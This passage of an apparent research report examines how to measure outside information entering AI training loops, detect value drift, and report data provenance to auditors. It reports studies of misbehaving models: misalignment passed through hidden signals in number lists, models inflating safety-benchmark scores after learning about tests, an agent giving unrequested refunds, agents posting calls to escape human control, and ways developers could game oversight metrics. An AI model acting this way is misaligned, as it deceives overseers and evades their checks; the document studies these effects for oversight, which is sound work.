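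Neither test would work on whole texts in the StableLM loops, where the texts differed but shared phrases. A developer could instead count the texts that contain a given phrase. With one seed for everything, the most common phrase in StableLM-2-1.6B's output was in 19% of texts after one generation, when the overall diversity score was still 0.90. If no phrase should appear in more than 1% of texts, the cutoff for a window of 512 texts would be 20, and this phrase would appear in about 95.

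### Looking for a dominant source

The adaptive proportion test could also check where documents come from. Suppose one website normally supplies 10% of the documents. In a window of 512 documents, it would supply about 51 on average, and the cutoff would be 87 for a false-alarm probability of 2⁻²⁰. About 96% of windows would reach that cutoff if the website's share doubled to 20%, but only about 12% would if it rose to 15%.

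A similar check could track the share of data from inside the loop. If half the documents should come from outside, each document's label, "inside" or "outside", is like a fair coin flip, for which the standard uses a window of 1,024 and a cutoff of 589. If the inside share rose to 60%, the test would raise an alarm in about 95% of the windows that start with an inside document.

This test is the closest counterpart to a health test on outside information, and it depends entirely on the labels. It would miss the model's own text if that text came back from the web labelled as outside, and it would accept replayed human documents. A developer who already knows the exact mix doesn't need a statistical test of it, so the test would mainly help catch pipeline errors that cause the actual mix to differ from the planned one.

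### How many false alarms to expect

A test that runs on every batch has many chances to raise a false alarm. The table gives the expected number of false alarms in a generation of 100,000 batches if the developer runs one test or 20 tests on each batch.

| False-alarm probability per test | One test per batch | 20 tests per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | 0.095 | 1.9 |
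| 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion) | 0.00009 | 0.002 |

Whether these rates are acceptable depends on how often serious faults occur. Suppose one occurs in one generation out of 20, and the tests catch 90% of them, raising one alarm for each fault caught. That gives 0.045 true alarms per generation. With 20 tests per batch, only about 2.3% of alarms would be real at 2⁻²⁰, compared with about 96% at 2⁻³⁰.

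The lower false-alarm rate makes each test less sensitive. For the website that normally supplies 10% of documents, the cutoff rises from 87 to 97, and the chance of detecting a doubled share in one window falls from 96% to 74%. This loss matters little if the fault lasts for many windows, because each window is another chance to detect it.

The same arithmetic applies to published accuracy figures. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) recommends monitoring calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In its experiments, a rise of at least 50% in this error predicted a significant loss of accuracy in the next round with 91% precision (the share of alarms that were right) and 87% recall (the share of losses caught). If half the rounds in those experiments led to a loss, the rule gave a false alarm in about 8.6% of the other rounds.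 In a healthier loop, where only one round in 50 leads to a loss, the same rule would have a precision of about 17%.

The calculated false-alarm rates also assume that documents arrive independently, which they often don't. If documents from the same website arrive in blocks of eight, about 5% of windows would reach the cutoff of 87, rather than the intended one in a million, even though the website's overall share is still 10%.

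Searching for the worst case also raises the risk of false alarms. If a developer checks whichever of 10,000 websites is most common in a window, the test has up to 10,000 chances to raise one. NIST's restart check has a similar flaw. According to *ICMC* (2018), a blogger's notes on a talk by Hill, the flaw makes sound high-entropy sources fail 60 times more often than expected.

One remedy is to set cutoffs by experiment. Hill (2024), in *The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs*, notes that the standard lets makers do this and fit the window size to the source, which can make the tests more powerful and bring the false-alarm rate closer to its target. A developer could similarly set a cutoff by running the test on past batches that caused no trouble, but 100,000 batches are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

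Measures that give only one reading per generation, such as anchor entropy, are much harder to calibrate. Even if Zhang's rule did give a warning in all five TinyStories runs, a rule that works only 55% of the time would do the same in about one in 20 five-run experiments. Estimating the false-alarm rate of Zhang's rule would take many complete loops that stayed healthy.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. Sönmez Turan and colleagues allow the maker of a random number generator to set separate cutoffs for intermittent and persistent failures, with a temporary halt for intermittent failures and a full stop for persistent ones. A developer could similarly set aside a suspicious batch at a low cutoff and stop training only at a higher one. A training loop can usually wait while someone examines the batch, unlike a generator that must keep supplying an application.

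## Whether a measure of outside information can detect value drift

The models in a training loop can change what they favour or refuse while still producing fluent, varied text. Tests for repetition or falling entropy could miss this value drift, so an overseer might hope that a low inflow of outside information would warn of it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*. They argue that a society of AI agents cannot continuously improve itself, stay completely isolated and remain safe all at once, and they call this the self-evolution trilemma.

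### The argument from isolation

Wang and colleagues define safety with a reference distribution π*, which gives every possible text the probability it should have under human standards. Almost all of the probability lies on a set of safe texts. They measure the agents' departure from safety in round t as the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π*‖P_t), where P_t is the distribution of the texts that the agents train on in that round.

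Suppose π* puts 99% of its probability on safe texts. The divergence is then at least 0.10 bits if 90% of the agents' texts are safe, and at least 0.92 bits if only half are.

In each round, the agents generate N texts, may filter them by their own standards, and train on what is left. The system is isolated if π* has no influence on its next state Θ_{t+1} except through its current state Θ_t:

P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, π*) = P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t).

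The data-processing inequality then gives

I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t),

so the agents can never know more about human values than they did at the start.

To show that divergence grows, Wang and colleagues turn to rare safe texts, such as a refusal of an unusual dangerous request. If a group A of such texts has probability 1/N, a round's sample will often contain none of them, as with Riis's rare words. The paper assumes that when A and its "neighbourhood" of similar texts are both missing, training reduces A's expected probability to at most

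(1 − η) P_t(A) + r_N,

where η is between 0 and 1 and r_N is a remainder. As A fades, either unsafe texts take its place or the safe texts become less varied. Both increase the divergence.

### What the proof leaves open

Two quantities can have nonzero mutual information only if both are uncertain. If π* is a single fixed distribution, as the definitions suggest, its mutual information with the agents is zero from the beginning. The inequality is meaningful only if π* could be any of several value systems and the agents' state contains evidence about which one is right.

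Even then, the inequality limits what the agents know but does little to limit how they behave. It allows the information to stay constant, as it would in a model that stopped changing. The divergence can even fall. Suppose 90% of the agents' texts are safe, and their own filter keeps 95% of the safe texts and 20% of the unsafe ones, chosen at random within each group. Then 97.7% of the remaining texts are safe, and the part of the divergence that comes from unsafe text drops from 0.10 to 0.007 bits. The agents have learned nothing new about human values, but they now act more consistently on what they already knew. Similarly, Lee and Liang's model improved at mathematics by filtering its own solutions.

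The growth in divergence therefore depends on the assumption about missing texts, which is much less secure than the inequality. If the neighbourhood is wide enough to count ordinary refusals as neighbours of unusual ones, it will rarely be missing. The assumption also sets no limit on r_N, and since A's probability is only about 1/N, a remainder of similar size could cancel the decline. It also covers only the rounds in which A is missing. In the other rounds A's share can rise, and under pure copying, as in Riis's model, the average does not change.

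Sampling noise provides a better argument for the same conclusion. Suppose a kind of safe text has a 50% share under both π* and the model, and noise moves the model's share to 40% or 60% with equal probability. The average is still 50%, but the divergence rises from zero to 0.03 bits in either case. Pure copying therefore increases the expected divergence without any assumption about neighbourhoods. With two categories and a million samples, the expected increase in the first round is less than a millionth of a bit. It would be much larger with many rare categories, though a reasonably good filter could still outweigh it.

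The paper's abstract calls a safe, isolated, self-evolving society impossible, but its formal corollary states that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards degradation, and only if some safe texts first become very rare.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) raises a different problem. It argues that human values do not provide a single fixed target, because people disagree, their views change, and AI systems may influence those changes. If π* moves, an isolated loop can stop matching human values even if the loop itself stays the same. This seems a sounder reason for wanting outside information than the argument from missing texts, but the mismatch would grow at the pace of social change and may not show up after 20 rounds of training.

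### Twenty rounds of self-training

Wang and colleagues also ran two small self-evolving systems based on the language model Qwen3-8B. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a shared memory. After each of 20 rounds, the researchers attacked the models with 50 harmful requests, using a method that searches for text to make a model comply. They also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health and law.

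In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, the attacks succeeded more often, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. The memory system became vulnerable to attacks more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster.

The paper reports no control that received outside data, so the decline could be due to isolation or to 20 rounds of any narrow training. A useful control would run the same number of updates but replace some of the agents' text with new human text. The experiment also tests the theory only loosely, because the theory describes models fitted directly to their own text, not models trained on rewards or given a memory.

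It is unclear whether the reinforcement-learning system was isolated. It followed *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), a framework designed around an external search engine. In the original version, both models search a copy of the English Wikipedia, and the questioner has to support its answers with passages it finds there. Wikipedia contains a great deal about human values, so a system that kept the search engine would not meet the isolation condition. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they kept it. If they removed it, they also removed the main check on whether the questioner's answers were true.

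Some of the damage after 20 rounds might also come from training far past the point where the method works. Yue and colleagues found that most of the benefit came early and that further rounds brought little or no improvement. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average score was 0.366 after one round, 0.372 after two and 0.360 after three.

Other evidence does link self-training to weaker safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested models from Absolute Zero, the self-play programming system that improved with almost no outside information. All of them became less safe. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, the share of safe responses to harmful requests trended clearly downward. An overseer who saw a low inflow would have been right to worry about these models. But the study compared models before and after self-training,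 so it cannot show that more outside data would have prevented the decline.

### How far people steered Moltbook

Wang and colleagues also present cases from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They describe it as a closed ecosystem. In one case, agents joined a made-up religion called Crustafarianism. In another, an account named WinWard called on machines to break free of human control, and other agents encouraged it.

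Later work suggests that Moltbook was far from closed. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much people were intervening. Agents on the network normally wake at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were ambiguous. Crustafarianism began with an account that posted irregularly. WinWard was one of four accounts that together produced about a third of all comments, often commenting on the same post within seconds of one another.

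These percentages are uncertain. The timing measure did not correlate with Li's other signs of human involvement, so the main evidence for it is what happened after a 44-hour shutdown. The paper states in one place that human-influenced agents returned first and in another that autonomous agents did.

However, the case against isolation does not depend on the timing. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users said they shaped their agents through source material, general direction and constraints more than by controlling individual posts. All of this is outside information, and some of it encouraged the behaviour that worried Wang and colleagues.

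The Moltbook cases are best treated as anecdotes, because Wang and colleagues selected striking threads and did not compare them with a sample of ordinary ones. The threads also do not show that any model's weights changed, so they may show how agents respond to provocative text but nothing about a training loop.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Values can also change when the inflow of outside information stays the same. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. The full study appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

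The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the plain number sequences and trained a "student" on them. The student, which began as the same model without the instruction, named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

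More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. When the teacher was a misaligned version of GPT-4.1, about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of aligned teachers. This happened even though Cloud and colleagues had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data.

The two owl experiments supplied the same outside information apart from a short instruction about owls, and surprisal would probably be similar for both sets of numbers. An overseer who measured only the inflow would have had no reason to expect different results. The students of well-behaved teachers also show that a model can keep its values, at least for one generation, when it trains on text from inside its own loop with almost no inflow.

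Tracking where the data came from would be more useful here than measuring its quantity. The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model or closely matched ones, as they normally do in a training loop. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if the two start from identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a student that imitates the teacher on any data will move in a compatible direction. A large share of text from the loop's own models is therefore a reason to check their values, but it does not show that those values have changed.

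Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open models trained with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect is therefore less worrying for loops that train all of a model's weights. LoRA does not explain every result, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier. They found it in GPT models too, but OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes those models.

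Traits can pass between models in other ways too. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from different models. Two traits, a tendency to doubt that the year is 2026 and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, largely depended on which model had written the answers. Removing the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect on the doubt about the year, but replacing those answers with another model's eliminated it. The main teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not share the student's starting weights, so Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation.

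### Outside data that change values broadly

A high inflow of outside information does not guarantee stable values either. The teacher in the number experiment had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, in which a model that has learned to write code with security flaws may also give hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as narrow fine-tuning leading to general misalignment.

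If a developer collected insecure code from outside the loop, a measure of outside information would count it as a healthy inflow. The code might also score well on epiplexity, since the model learns from it. But its effect on the model's values depends on context. Cloud and colleagues used a control teacher whose training examples explicitly requested insecure code, and that teacher remained aligned. Such a request adds little information to a dataset, but it can apparently determine whether a model becomes misaligned.

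Practicing on outside tasks can make an agent less safe, even without any training. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent practice on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The tasks and their tests came from outside the agent and probably contained nothing about whether to refuse harmful requests.

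### The training stage that moves values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four open models through fine-tuning on example answers and then through training on preferences to find out when models acquire their values. At regular intervals, they had each model answer 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic.

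Fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. When one 3-billion-parameter model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. Most of the change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, made the same model 15 points more supportive. Both shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, as 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

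Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on preferences rarely changes these positions, although two of the three methods they tested raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points. Still, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* supports the emphasis on fine-tuning. Versions of Gemini with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished products on safety tests. Google DeepMind does not extend the claim to other model families.

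An average over all of a loop's training data could therefore be misleading. For example, a developer might add a trillion tokens of new human text to pretraining but have the current model write all the example answers for fine-tuning. The total inflow would be very high, but the data most likely to determine the next model's values would come entirely from inside the loop.

### Counting bits about human values

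An overseer could count information about human values separately, starting with people's preference judgements. A choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit, but that bit may not be about values. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style, such as length or tone.

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons, and the two answers take different positions in only 5% of them. Those 5,000 comparisons can carry at most 5,000 bits about the positions. If raters choose the answer that matches their own view 80% of the time, each of those comparisons carries at most 0.28 bits about that view, for a total of at most roughly 1,400 bits.

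Many of those bits may repeat earlier information. Recording whether people favour, oppose or are neutral on each of 11 topics takes at most 11 × log₂ 3, or about 17 bits. Real values are far more detailed, but a small amount of information can evidently settle a model's position on a topic, and that amount would be too small to notice in a total of billions of bits.

An overseer could not tell from even a careful count of bits which way a model's values are moving. Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. They could label either answer as preferred. Both labellings contain at most 9,453 bits, yet they push a model in opposite directions. The size of the shift also depends on the training method. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised one model's support on immigration by 53 points, SimPO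 raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged.

An AI can also learn the wrong thing from human feedback. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that remembers getting good ratings after refunds and begins to offer refunds nobody has asked for. The ratings are real information about what customers like, but they leave out the interests of the business. An overseer would need to know whose judgements entered the loop and what they were about, as well as how many there were.

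A low count is still somewhat useful as a warning. If nobody has supplied a new judgement on a subject for ten generations, the loop has received no direct evidence of any change in people's views on it.

### Testing values on an anchor set

Value drift is a change in how a model behaves, so the most direct way to detect it is to give every generation the same questions. The 550 questions used by Bhatia and colleagues could serve as an anchor set. With 50 questions per topic and five answers to each, there are 250 answers per topic. If these were independent and half of them supported a position, the standard error would be about 3.2 percentage points, or 4.5 points for the difference between two generations. A 38-point shift would be obvious, but a 2-point shift could not be distinguished from sampling error. Small shifts in the same direction could add up, so the developer should compare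 each generation with both the first and the previous one.

As one remedy, Wang and colleagues similarly propose comparing the agents with the original model at regular intervals and going back to an earlier version if the agents have moved too far. This needs no estimate of outside information. They also propose raising the sampling temperature, which would make the agents' text more varied but, by their own inequality, cannot add information about human values.

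A fixed test can miss drift that appears only in certain settings. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, 50% of a student model's answers named the wolf when the test used the system prompt from its training (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). With no system prompt, 13% did, close to the original model's 9%. An overseer should therefore repeat the anchor questions under several system prompts, including those used in training.

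Models may also learn to do well on the test. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about a test can inflate the score. Keeping the anchor questions out of the training data would help. Using a judge from outside the loop would also help, because a judge that changed along with the models might not detect the drift.

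Looking inside the model could provide a check that does not rely on its answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Such a comparison could alert an overseer to an unexpected subject in the training data, but the overseer would still have to test whether the model's values had changed.

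## Reporting outside information to an overseer

An overseer outside the company, such as a regulator, knows only what the developer reports about its training loop. The overseer would learn very little from a single number, because a loop can train on plenty of human text that it already holds, or collect millions of verdicts that contain nothing about values. A report that listed each kind of evidence separately would be more useful.

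### A ledger for one invented generation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer trains generation 7 of its model on 2 trillion tokens, and an independent assessor checks the developer's claims. The first part of the ledger covers text, measured in billions of tokens.

| Origin | Tokens used | Repeats of earlier data | New outside text claimed by the developer | New outside text credited |
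|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text licensed from publishers | 40 | 4 | 36 | 33 |
| Instrument readings | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| New web pages by unknown authors | 300 | 120 | 137 | 0 |
| Text from another developer's models | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Human text replayed from earlier generations | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the loop's own models | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 524 | 233 | 43 |

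For the web pages, the developer subtracts repeats and assumes that 24% of the rest is AI text, based on Visokay and colleagues' estimate for web pages in general. The assessor credits none of the web pages because no record shows which ones people wrote. The assessor also rejects 3 billion licensed tokens that lack collection records.

New outside text makes up about 12% of the training data by the developer's count and 2% by the assessor's. The grounding fraction, which also includes replayed human text, is about 22%. An overseer needs both the share of new text and the grounding fraction, because replayed text can help keep a training loop stable but doesn't provide information about facts that have since changed.

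The second part covers learning, feedback and alarms.

| Entry | Recorded | Credited as outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable bits per billion tokens of licensed text | 30 million (range 22 to 38 million) | 22 million bits |
| Learnable bits per billion tokens of instrument readings | 6 million (range 2 to 10 million) | 2 million bits |
| People's comparisons of two answers | 200,000, of which 8,000 concern values | at most 200,000 bits, of which 8,000 concern values |
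| Laboratory tests of the model's predictions | 5,000, half of them passed | at most 5,000 bits |
| Verdicts from stored tests and proof checkers | 50 million, 10% of them passed | none |
| Health-test alarms | 3 | not applicable |

The learnable bits are the excess description length of a shuffled sample of a billion tokens. For the licensed text, the average loss on the first pass through the sample is 0.03 bits per token above the final loss on held-out text, so the sample contains 30 million learnable bits. The range comes from repeating the run with other samples, and the assessor credits the lower end. Estimates from separate batches can't be added together, so there is no total for the whole generation.

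The stored tests and proof checkers return up to 23 million bits that are new to the model, but the loop already contains everything that determines them. If the ledger combined all the verdicts into one total, people's comparisons would make up less than 1% of it, and the total would hardly change if people made no comparisons for a year.

The ledger should record the cause of each alarm and the response to it. Two of the three alarms might come from a crawler that kept saving the same error page, and the third from a website whose share of a batch had doubled. The ledger should also give the expected number of false alarms. If that number is 0.002 for the generation and documents arrive independently, three alarms almost certainly have a real cause.

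### Who makes the claim and who checks it

The ledger's two columns, claims and credits, come from the validation of random number generators, where the lower figure also counts. Barker and colleagues explain that the American scheme involves the maker, an accredited laboratory and a validation programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart. The programme reviews the documentation before it certifies the source. The German scheme has the same three roles, and its certification authority can demand more evidence.

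Hall and Celi (2023), in *Lessons Learned Validating 90B Entropy Sources*, tell makers of entropy sources that they cannot calculate min-entropy simply from how often each value occurs in their samples. By analogy, a developer could not support its claim about web pages by running a detector on a sample. It would have to explain why its collection method should deliver writing that is new to the loop, for example because a publisher's contract rules out AI drafts and requires unpublished work.

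The assessor could then check the records of randomly chosen documents labelled as outside text. If the assessor checks 300 and finds no false label, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such labels are false, provided the records are genuine.

Hall and Celi also report seeing health tests that used a higher or lower entropy figure than the assessed one, and they expect makers to explain the difference. A developer could make the same mistake by setting its alarm cutoffs from the planned data mix after an assessor credited the loop with much less outside information.

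The analogy is weakest on timing. Unlike a noise source, a training loop is meant to change, so an assessor would have to repeat much of the work for every generation.

### Assessors who already have access

Checking such a ledger would require access to training data and logs, which some outsiders may now be able to get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, was receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says it cannot publish training information because of its commercial value, and presents evaluators' access as the alternative. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (Apollo Research,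 METR, Transluce and Goodfire), each with an agreed scope that would have to cover any audit of training data.

METR has already completed one large assessment at Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and used about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that scores on a capability index were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the ranges in a ledger should reflect the analyst's choices as well as sampling error.

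The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (2026) reports a more serious restriction. Anthropic did not let METR assess how much computing power went to capabilities research compared with safety research.

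If the developer redacts a line in the ledger that the assessor has checked, the assessor can still confirm that the line is sound. If the assessor never saw the evidence for a line, that line should get no credit.

Embedded assessors can also publicly disagree with their hosts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

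Critics doubt that this amounts to oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also quotes a commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to have evaluators help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. A ledger of training data seems to fit that description, but the objection about authority remains. Random number schemes address this objection by having a public body decide whether to issue a certificate, a power METR does not have.

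### What disclosure laws ask for

The law requires developers to report much less than this ledger contains. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. In the Commission's template, developers state whether they used synthetic data and which models generated it. They can give the total amount of text as one of three bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the invented developer, with 2 trillion, would tick the same box as a developer with 2 billion.

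California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must say whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". A developer with 1% synthetic data and one with 99% could both answer yes. Neither law requires developers to report how much of the data was new to the loop.

### The dispute over perplexity

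AI companies are already arguing about whether perplexity, a related measure, could be used to limit how capable their models become. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have since backed perplexity as a shared measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

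Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and they could also look for better training methods while they waited.

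In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe such unused progress as an overhang. A company's models could catch up very quickly if the company broke the limit or the limit were relaxed. They still think the proposal would help, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates.

To measure inflow, a developer keeps the model fixed and computes its surprisal on different texts. Higher surprisal is a sign that a text may be new. Developers use the same arithmetic to compare models' capabilities, but they keep the text fixed and treat lower surprisal as a sign of progress.

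The two can move independently. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let data accumulate, test loss improved although the loop received no new outside data.

A better model also makes the same data look less new. Based on the losses OpenAI has published, the same code, if similar to OpenAI's own, has about 23% less surprisal under a recent model than under GPT-3.5. To separate changes in the model from changes in the data, the developer could score each generation's data with a fixed reference model as well as the current one.

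Comparisons between companies are harder because their tokenizers and data differ. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that this is acceptable at first, since the change in perplexity within one family of models matters most. Likewise, a ledger's main purpose is to compare generations of one loop.

### How a developer could inflate the figures

If a high figure brings a reward, such as permission to continue training, a developer has a reason to raise it without adding anything useful. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter "Z". It has infinite perplexity on text that contains one, though it might be extremely capable. This trick would make a strong model look weak under a perplexity limit. It would also inflate a measure of inflow, since every incoming document with a "Z" would have infinite surprisal.

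Adding random digits is a cruder way to raise surprisal. Excess description length would discount them, but a developer could inflate that measure too, either by choosing a larger sample or a learning rate that raises the early losses, or by making the starting model forget a subject and then counting the relearning as new information. An assessor could prevent much of this by fixing the sample size and training recipe in advance and using the previously released model as the starting point.

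False labels are harder to handle. Suppose the invented developer sends 100 billion tokens of its own output to a supplier, which rewrites them and sells them back as licensed text. If the assessor accepts the supplier's records, the credited share of new outside text rises from about 2% to about 7%. Mislabeling could also happen innocently, if a publisher's writers used the developer's chatbot without saying so. Detectors and watermarks would catch only some of this text, so the assessor would need to examine the supplier's records as well as the developer's.

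Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors of a perplexity limit would have to read the training code and datasets, and might have to train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. It may also be unclear what counts as gaming the limit, for instance when a company switches to an unusual tokenizer or stops training its models to predict the next token. Larsen and colleagues would start with a baseline standard and amend it as problems appeared.

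An overseer could also weaken the incentive by asking developers to explain large changes in their figures rather than rewarding high ones. Requiring a minimum share of outside text could do harm. It would penalise a loop like Absolute Zero, which improved at programming with almost no outside information, and favour a loop that bought large amounts of text its model could learn little from.

### Costs and secrecy

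The measurements use little compute compared with training. Three runs for each of the two learnable-bits entries use 6 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the generation's 2 trillion, and the assessor's own runs would double that. Staff time probably costs more than the compute. Collection records take little work if the developer makes them when the data arrive, but they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

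The report lines that are easiest to produce may also be the most useful. In Zhang's experiment on TinyStories, a record of the planned data mix would have given at least as early a warning as the entropy alarm. Counts of repeats can reveal a faulty sampling program before the model trains on its output. The case for the learnable-bits lines is weaker because researchers have not yet shown that these estimates predict degeneration in a large loop. A developer could start by reporting provenance, repeats and alarms, and treat the other lines as research.

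Secrecy is likely to be the main objection. Pachocki acknowledges that even publishing perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. A full ledger would reveal much more, including the developer's suppliers and how much of its training relies on synthetic text. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's work removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers, and it would presumably say the same of a data recipe.

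The validation of random number generators offers a partial solution. As Barker and colleagues explain, the laboratory prepares a full entropy assessment report and a separate document for public use. A developer could similarly show the assessor the whole ledger and publish only the credited share of new outside text, the number of human judgements about values and the unresolved alarms. Even if the developer gave the share in bands, such as "under 1%" and "1% to 5%", the public would learn more than from the European template, without the developer revealing anything about its suppliers to competitors.
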